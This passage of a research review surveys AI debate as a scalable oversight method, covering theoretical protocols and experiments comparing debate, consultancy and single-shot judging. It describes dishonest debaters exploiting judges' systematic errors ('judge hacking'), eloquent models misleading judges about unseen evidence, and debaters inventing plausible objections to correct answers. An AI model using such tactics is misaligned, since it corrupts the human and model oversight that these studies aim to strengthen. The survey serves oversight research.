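Prover-estimator debate still follows a short route through an argument, but does not require Bob to find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced the protocol, in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They then split that subclaim, and continue until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns rewards mainly by finding errors in Bob's estimates.

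Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. After another split like this, he is off by about one point. Alice now needs to locate the flaw, which neither debater can do.

But Bob could also use low estimates against an honest Alice. The protocol therefore works for her only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot cause large doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, stability requires:

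probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means a robust argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, at least a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ε = 1/4 is enough to change the conclusion for certain, and ρ = 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, one error anywhere overturns it, so ε = 1/100 and ρ = 100.

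Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward close to what her accuracy earns. But the computation Bob's strategy requires grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, so each split has to be small. Unstable arguments lose even when they are true. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

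Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim to pursue at random, with odds set by the protocol. If Alice claims that two thirds of papers support her when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must not support her, so a random pick among them catches a lie at least that often. If she claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

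With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, one run catches a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate 300 times catches it about 99% of the time, while an honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take almost a million judgements. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better using only human judgements, with no information about how people reach them, so the difficulty with delicate arguments isn't specific to their protocol.

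### How much the judge has to read

Debate transcripts can be long, but a judge may need only a tiny part of one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the cost as the number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge must inspect. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs at most:

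log₂(s) + 3

The logarithm is the number of bits that identify the step Bob chose, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and its result. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge therefore reads 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads only has to grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

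This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not solve the obfuscation problem. It also counts bits without accounting for how hard each one is to judge. A judge may need an hour to decide whether a step in a legal argument is sound, even though the answer is only one bit.

### A judge with predictable mistakes

When the verdict depends on so few checks, one mistake by the judge can decide the debate. Suppose the judge always misreads receipt 7 as 60 dollars. Alice can put her entire error there and tell the truth about everything else. Bob then loses even though he correctly leads the judge to receipt 7. Winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*.

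*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates. High average accuracy offers little protection, because a judge who is right about 99% of claims is still vulnerable if a debater can steer the argument to the other 1%.

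Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could help. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three are wrong on the same claims, the vote is still wrong on 10%, and adding judges with the same bias doesn't lower that rate. They leave open how best to combine judges' confidence, whether judges should deliberate, and whether juries should include both people and models.

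Irving and colleagues had already worried that people might reject true arguments that contradict their beliefs, and they too suggested majority votes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts examined on a logic task came from the model judge's own logical errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winning argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which describes how debate might help show that a model is safe, says that good human judgements will probably be among the hardest requirements to meet.

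### What the theory predicts

If the theory applies to real debaters, a judge should become more accurate as both debaters improve, because better debaters find more flaws and explain them more clearly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also suggests that better debaters would help, since even its skilled human debaters did not make the best use of the available evidence. But skill also helps a liar make arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Elasky and colleagues report that in 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate, and found that oversight became less successful in all of them as the system being overseen grew stronger.

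An honest debater should also beat an equally capable liar. When debaters are assigned sides, the honest debater's win rate equals the judge's accuracy, so a rate above 50% is not enough to show that debate helps. If a judge would have picked the right answer 80% of the time alone, and the honest debater wins 75% of debates, the debate has made the judge less accurate.

Debate should produce more correct verdicts than consultancy, even when the consultant writes as much as both debaters together. The judge's opinion should also settle before the debate ends. If each new statement still reverses it, the verdict may depend mainly on who spoke last.

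## Do judges decide better after two models argue opposite answers?

Judges decide better after a debate with assigned sides when the debaters can show them evidence the judges could not otherwise see. When model judges already have all the material, debate usually helps them little and makes some of them less accurate. In most experiments, debate produces better verdicts than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But consultancy is a weak baseline because researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In a 2026 test on unfamiliar scientific topics, debate helped people more than it helped most models, though people still chose the right answer less than 60% of the time.

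### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

To test whether debate helps a weak judge, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. In most early experiments, they created that gap using hard reading questions from a dataset called QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote.

The first attempts were two 2022 studies in which Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers, first in one round and then in two. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Zachary Kenton and colleagues in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

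Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They chose questions about science-fiction stories that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each speech, a debater could show the judge up to 250 characters of the story, which the software highlighted so the judge knew the quotes were genuine.

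After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The scoring rewarded accuracy and discouraged delay:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Another round is worth its penalty if it raises the judge's probability for the right answer from 80% to 85%, which adds about 0.09 to the judge's score, but not if it raises the probability only to 82%, which adds less than 0.04.

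Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The mistakes had different causes. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or passage. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or right after changing sides.

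When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the format to matter.

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a large gain with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech and picked the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges were language models and 21 people. The researchers chose the people from 30 recruits, based on how much they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were.

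| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The last figure for people comes from the readers who helped build the dataset. Debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between a model judge that knew only the question and one that had read the story. For human judges, it closed nearly all of the gap.

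Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. As the theory predicts, all the debaters argued better when they defended the right answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a similar contrast for models trained to win.

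### What the quotes contribute

In the bookshop example, the judge could redo the sum. Now suppose only the debaters can see the receipt. The judge doesn't know what Benjamin bought, so can only guess between 280 and 295 dollars. If one debater shows the line "three history books at 30 dollars" and software confirms that it is genuine, the judge learns a fact they could not have worked out by reasoning. The dishonest debater can leave lines out but cannot forge them, and the honest debater can show whatever the other leaves out. Once every line has been shown, the judge can add them up without relying on either debater's argument.

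Kenton and colleagues point out that judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did better with the quotes alone than with the quotes and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate did not help. The debaters wrote their first speeches simultaneously and could answer each other only in later rounds, so the judges apparently gained little from rebuttal, the part of debate that theorists rely on. Opposition may still have improved the selection of quotes, because each debater had a reason to reveal passages that the other would rather hide.

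Judges also do not always have verified quotes to rely on. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models argue about an image that the judge cannot see, so the judge depends on their descriptions. The researchers warn that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the image.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these gains extend to other tasks. They used nine sets of questions with two possible answers, taking 128 questions from each set. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, the judge had all the information the debaters had. These five covered school maths, formal logic, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and a broad range of academic subjects. The last set used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

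Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides over three rounds, and four models acted as judges. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three kinds of task. The comparison with direct question answering, in which the judge saw the question and both answers but no arguments, was less favourable to debate:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly, text hidden | Debate compared with answering directly, nothing hidden |
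|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The column for tasks with nothing hidden excludes the image questions, on which debate also made no clear difference (p = 0.11).

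Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, which had no information that it lacked. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the fairest tests of a weak judge with stronger debaters, and debate helped them slightly at best. Even on the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when the researchers gave it the text.

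A debater can win without any evidence if the question is ambiguous enough. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about common misconceptions in which Gemini Pro 1.5 gave the wrong verdict. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two others, the debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly affect accuracy, and neither did showing the judge worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step either had no clear effect or lowered its accuracy, although the same instruction helped single-shot judges in Soumik's tests. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that writes out its reasoning attends less to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own. Position bias was often stronger in debate than in the other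 formats. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that training models as debate judges might help, because models have been trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates.

Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on the hidden-text tasks but hardly improved their accuracy on the others. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, used a similar design with questions about common misconceptions. More capable models scored higher as judges but not as debaters, because both sides of the debate improved together. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a capable judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But a more capable model would also know more of the answers without a debate, so the judges' rising scores do not show that debate helped them.

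### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In the usual version of consultancy, the researcher assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge's accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = ½ × share of right answers accepted + ½ × share of wrong answers rejected

A judge that believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. The model judges tested by Khan and colleagues scored slightly higher, at 54%. A judge would also score 54% by accepting 90% of the right answers and 82% of the wrong ones. In debate, a judge cannot believe everyone, because the debaters argue for opposite answers.

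Michael and colleagues chose this arrangement to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, this training may make a model persuasive whether or not it is right. The even split also makes consultancy comparable with debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong.

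It makes consultancy a poor model of ordinary advice, though. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday situation in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, and most models that people consult are right more than half the time. If the consultant is right on a share c of questions, the judge's accuracy becomes:

accuracy = c × share of right answers accepted + (1 − c) × share of wrong answers rejected

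Suppose a consultancy judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while a more sceptical debate judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the adviser is right half the time, consultancy gives 55% accuracy and debate gives 70%. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives about 82% and debate about 78%. Debate is more accurate only when the adviser is right less than 80% of the time.

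The figure of 0.88 comes from Kenton and colleagues, who also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. In the matching version of debate, one debater defended the answer it chose and the other had to argue against it.

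Judges were no longer more accurate with debate when the alternative was open consultancy. They did better with consultancy on the hidden-text questions. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. But when the model had chosen a wrong answer, judges caught the mistake much more often in debate. Consultancy may therefore suit someone who wants as many correct verdicts as possible from a good adviser, while debate suits someone for whom an undetected mistake does serious harm, such as a developer who uses the verdicts for training.

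A reader of the online post about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposed a stricter test. The consultant would write eight arguments for each answer and submit whichever one the judge found most convincing. This would show whether the most convincing argument tends to support the correct answer. The reader admitted, however, that no current model could predict a judge that well.

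### People who start with the wrong idea

Judges of real disputes often have an opinion before they hear the arguments. Salman Rahman and colleagues studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people hold strong views. They divided the judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Participants first said what they believed about a development in general, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose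 between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their choice before the debate shows how well they would have done without it.

In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending it cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other debater had to argue that supersonic passenger aircraft had never worked, and replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

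Across five experiments, 507 people took part. The main debate experiment had 92 participants, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another 80 people read what a single consultant had to say and could ask it questions, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The reported percentages translate into these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 | 41 |
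| Of those, switched to the wrong answer | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Wrong at the start | 54 | 39 |
| Of those, switched to the right answer | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

This breakdown is better evidence for debate than the rise in accuracy. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if people had changed their minds at random. But in that case, people who were right would have changed their minds as often as people who were wrong, which is roughly what happened in consultancy. After a debate, people who were wrong changed their minds about three times as often as people who were right.

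The benefit was still modest. Accuracy among the 92 people was 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong at the end. Among those who began with the true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

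Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although they became no more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and confident people were right more often. In a larger sample that included other participants who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

To see whether people had learned something general, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 participants about a claim other than the one they had just seen debated. For example, someone convinced by a debate about the American ban that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, though the second figure was not significantly better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over,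 but the sample is too small to tell.

### The same debates before model judges

Model judges knew much more than people about these topics before the debates began, and gained less from them.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
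| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

After debate, GPT-5.2 gained a net 11 correct verdicts out of 198, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost a net 12 out of 190. These changes are almost the same size, although by the usual standard only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant. The verdicts cover only about 100 pairs of statements, each judged with the arguments in both orders, so they carry less information than the same number of separate questions would. These results don't show that debate helps one company's models and not another's.

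Claude's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a skilled speaker, and an argument for the false statement can lead it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

Much of the small models' loss came from position bias. After the debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. The same change in order lowered Gemma's accuracy from 67.7% to 27.3%. These judges mostly favoured whoever spoke first, so debate added a source of error to questions they could have answered fairly well alone.

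Carro and colleagues also tried to give models false beliefs, to match the people who had started out wrong. They instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, then showed it the debates. GPT-5.2 moved further toward its assigned belief, going from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief. But the researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the argument.

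Rahman and colleagues used a similar method, and their models with assigned personas judged more accurately than people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as people. Assigning a model beliefs or a persona is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it would handle a false belief acquired in training.

### Several judges for each debate

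Combining the verdicts of several people helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues grouped participants who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for both gains). Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading one. If three people were each right that often and made their errors independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. Some participants also discussed the debate in groups before giving a final answer, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

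For panels of models with assigned beliefs, neither voting nor a larger panel significantly improved accuracy. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas caused the improvement.

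### How far ten topics can go

All of these results rest on 100 pairs of statements about ten topics. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, no subject experts checked them, and some are open to dispute. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but a judge could reasonably argue that printed tissue falls short of an organ.

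Most of the false statements also imply that an existing technology does not exist, so people may have learned from the debates that the technology is real without getting better at weighing arguments. The questions mainly require factual knowledge, so they reveal little about disputes that depend on a long chain of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 was also not far ahead of the best judges, and a stronger debater might have taught them more or misled them more often.

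### Evidence, skill or an open mind

Debate helped judges most when they lacked evidence that a debater could show them, which makes the experiments look less contradictory. Readers who cannot see a story start near 50% accuracy and know nothing that conflicts with what they learn. The people in the 2026 experiment were in a similar position, because few of them knew much about exascale computing or mirror molecules, and a debater could tell them.

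Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill. An opponent can point to the faulty step in a proof, but the judge still has to recognise the fault, which Gemini Pro 1.5 often failed to do on logic problems. For debate to help, the debaters must also know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found much the same with a single critic.

Debate also helps more when the initial judgment is uncertain. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), models debated a first model's labels for how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every label improved 249 of them and worsened 236. The improvements were concentrated among labels the first model had been unsure about. Where it had been confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse, often because a debater had made up a plausible objection to a correct label. The researchers therefore limited debate to the least certain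 14% of cases. Carro and colleagues found slightly larger gains among people who had been less confident at the start, but chance could explain the difference.

This also helps explain why people judged better than models in one study and worse in another. In debates about hidden stories, where neither could know the answer beforehand, people were right 88% of the time and models 76%. In debates about published science, GPT-5.2 was right 90% of the time and people 58%, mostly because the model knew more to begin with. The hidden stories are the better test of judging itself, but the models in that test date from 2023.

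All of these experiments use free-form debate, where the two sides argue in ordinary prose instead of repeatedly splitting a claim into smaller parts, as the theorists propose. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format as a way for weaker judges to supervise stronger models.

### The comparison that matters for single-shot judging

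Testing whether debate improves on single-shot judging requires giving the same judge the same two answers and the same material, with and without the arguments. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't show this, because the judge reads arguments in both cases. Experiments that withhold the text from the judge don't show it either, unless the judge could not have been given the text.

In the maths and logic tasks used by Kenton and colleagues, where nothing was hidden from the judge, direct question answering (choosing an option without a debate) was ordinary single-shot judging. The two options were complete programs written to solve the problem in the maths task, and full chains of reasoning in the logic task. On most of the other tasks the options were short answers, so the judge had no reasoning to inspect until the debaters supplied some.

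The before-and-after design of Carro and colleagues is also close, since each judge sees both statements before any argument. Its one gap is that each judge answers twice, and some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. A group that answered twice without reading any arguments would show how many.

By this standard, the evidence that debate improves on a single reading is weak for model judges. Two studies made the comparison with nothing hidden from the judge. Of their 12 judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 did significantly better after a debate, Gemma 7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse, and the other seven showed no clear change. The debates also took far more computation. Kenton and colleagues had the debater write four drafts of each of six speeches and choose the best draft each time, which takes 30 model calls before the judge starts reading.

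## When does adding one critic help a weaker judge?

One critic helps a weaker judge when the critic is clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with a single reading, debate with one critic greatly improved the judge's score in three of eight tests on code, logic puzzles and maths, and may have helped a little in a fourth. It made almost no difference in three and lowered the score in one. The judges that gained most ended up about as accurate as their critics, so much of the benefit may come from adopting the critic's verdict. Speeches after the critic's first assessment added almost nothing.

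### Five pairs of models

The eight tests come from Elasky and colleagues, who used two copies of a strong model as proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family as judge. The critic could agree with the answer, but neither debater could change sides later. The judge was warned that the proposer had an incentive to deny its mistakes, and was told to require a concrete failing input before marking a program wrong.

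In May 2026 the team reported results for five pairs. The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, each requiring a program that passes hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

| Pair (debater, then judge) | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
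|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen (Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B) | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Small Qwen (Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B) | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss (120B, 20B) | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini (3.1 Pro, 3 Flash) | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Opus (4.6, 4.5) | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% |

In an earlier study, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. This was partly because some benchmark questions were faulty. The team checked the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and found at least one flaw in 646 of them. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both endpoints. For 1 to 10 January, that gives ten dates, but the hidden test required nine, so a judge that approved the correct program would be marked wrong.

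### Debate against consultancy

In the May results, debate raised macro-F1 (the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers) by 14.0 points over consultancy for both large Qwen and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Opus. It had no clear effect for gpt-oss or small Qwen, although the tests could have missed gains of about 3 to 5 points. Extra computation does not explain large Qwen's gain, because a second consultant with its own answer did not significantly improve the judge's score.

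Elasky and colleagues at first left maths out because, in pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. This happened even on olympiad problems only a few months old, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. A critic could therefore correctly object to a step but be wrong about the answer. In June, the team added three sets of maths problems anyway, still marking only the final answer.

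The table shows the change in percentage points when the judge reads a full debate instead. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

| Task and pair | Macro-F1, against consultancy | Accuracy, against consultancy | Balanced accuracy, against consultancy | Macro-F1, against a single reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
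| Logic, Gemini | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Logic, Opus | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.2 |
| Code, large Qwen | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +17.2 |
| Code, gpt-oss | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Code, small Qwen | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Maths, large Qwen | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 | +4.9 |
| Maths, gpt-oss | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 | −0.4 |
| Maths, small Qwen | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 | −5.0 |

The team checked whether more evenly split verdicts could explain the gains in macro-F1. In large Qwen's code results, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, which is far too small to explain the 14-point gain.

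With Youden's J as the measure, debate still did significantly better in the same five tests: both logic pairs, large Qwen on code and maths, and gpt-oss on maths. (A change in J is always twice the change in balanced accuracy.)

These checks show whether there is a gain, but its size depends on the measure. For large Qwen on maths, a gain of 15.5 points in macro-F1 corresponds to a gain of 2.5 points in accuracy, or about 18 more correct verdicts on 738 problems. Macro-F1 gives wrong answers half the total weight however few there are, so a judge that caught hardly any of them before gains a lot by catching some.

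### Debate against a single reading

The last column matters most for anyone choosing between debate and ordinary judging. Its baseline is what Elasky and colleagues call opening-only consultancy. Despite the name, nobody argues, and the judge sees only the problem and the answer.

The three large gains from May remain in this comparison, but the maths gains mostly do not. A consultant's speeches lowered large Qwen's score on maths from 0.641 to 0.535, which accounts for about two thirds of debate's apparent advantage there. The gpt-oss gain disappears, and small Qwen's judge did better without the debate. In the team's reading of the transcripts, full consultancy also led judges to agree with wrong answers far more often than the other formats did.

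The baseline also changes which mistakes debate prevents. Compared with consultancy, debate reduced wrong approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful May pairs. Compared with a single reading, debate still reduced them for Gemini and large Qwen, though by less for Gemini. But the Opus judge wrongly approved 18.5% of all answers after debate, up from 16.0% after a single reading. Its improvement came from wrong rejections, which fell from 21.0% of answers to 0.8% because the critic persuaded it to accept many correct grids it had rejected when reading alone.

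Part of large Qwen's gain on code came from a poor prompt. The original instructions pushed the judge so hard to find a counterexample that it sometimes made one up. In one case it rejected a correct program, claiming that a line would overwrite the end of a list, when the line above prevented this. With simpler instructions, the judge's score for a single reading rose from 0.661 to 0.746. The larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801 with the original instructions. Adding the critic's opening assessment brought all three to about 0.85, a gain of 18.5 points for the original judge, 10.1 for the same judge with simpler instructions and 4.6 for Qwen3.5-122B.

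### A critic that judges better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it.

The first condition fits the May results closely. The middle column below is the critic's macro-F1, calculated from its published error rates, minus the judge's macro-F1 for a single reading. The last column shows how much the judge gained from reading the critic's opening.

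| Pair | Critic's advantage over the judge, in points | Judge's gain from the critic's opening, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen, code | +19.5 | +18.5 |
| Gemini, logic | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Opus, logic | +12.0 | +14.0 |
| Small Qwen, code | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss, code | −5.8 | −1.6 |

A critic's skill at checking answers helps only a judge that lacks that skill. Every debater here was better at checking answers than at producing them, as models usually are. They solved 60% to 74% of problems alone and, as critics, classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. That advantage is a familiar explanation for why critics help, but it does not explain the gains here, because gpt-oss and small Qwen had it too and their judges gained little or nothing.

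A critic can also outscore a judge when both are the same model. Qwen3.5-122B scored about 0.86 as a critic and 0.80 as a judge of the same answers, probably because the judge's instructions were more aggressively sceptical. Part of a judge's apparent weakness may therefore come from a worse prompt.

The two columns nearly match, so in the three successful pairs a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly, got labels of about the same quality, and saved a model call. The usual argument for keeping the judge is that the developer trusts the weaker model. But a judge whose verdicts are only as good as the critic's gives little protection if the critic starts to mislead it.

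### Checking or repeating

The second condition concerns whether the judge checks an objection or just repeats it. For example, if a critic says that 100, 90 and 90 do not add up to 295, the judge could add the numbers itself, or it could write that the critic has found an arithmetic error without checking.

One code problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. A node's subtree includes the node and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, which is too lenient. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, from a root with two leaves (3 + 1 + 1), but the program would accept a total of 3. Without the critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem, added one trivial case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3,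 and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed on an easier objection. The critic noted that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. In its table of checks, the judge attributed to the program a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

The team had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts to see how common each behaviour was. After a full debate, the judges in the three successful pairs had done their own checking in 91% to 100% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, while small Qwen's judge dropped from 67% to 53%. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop as large as the gpt-oss judge's.

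The evidence for this second condition is weaker than for the first. The two conditions held together in three pairs and failed together in two, so the experiment cannot show whether checking matters once the critic is better than the judge. The gpt-oss judge also did not simply copy its critic. Copying would have lowered its score from 0.789 to 0.731, but the score stayed at 0.773 or above. A judge that does not check can also ignore a critic that is right, as in the case of the input of zero.

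### How good must the critic be?

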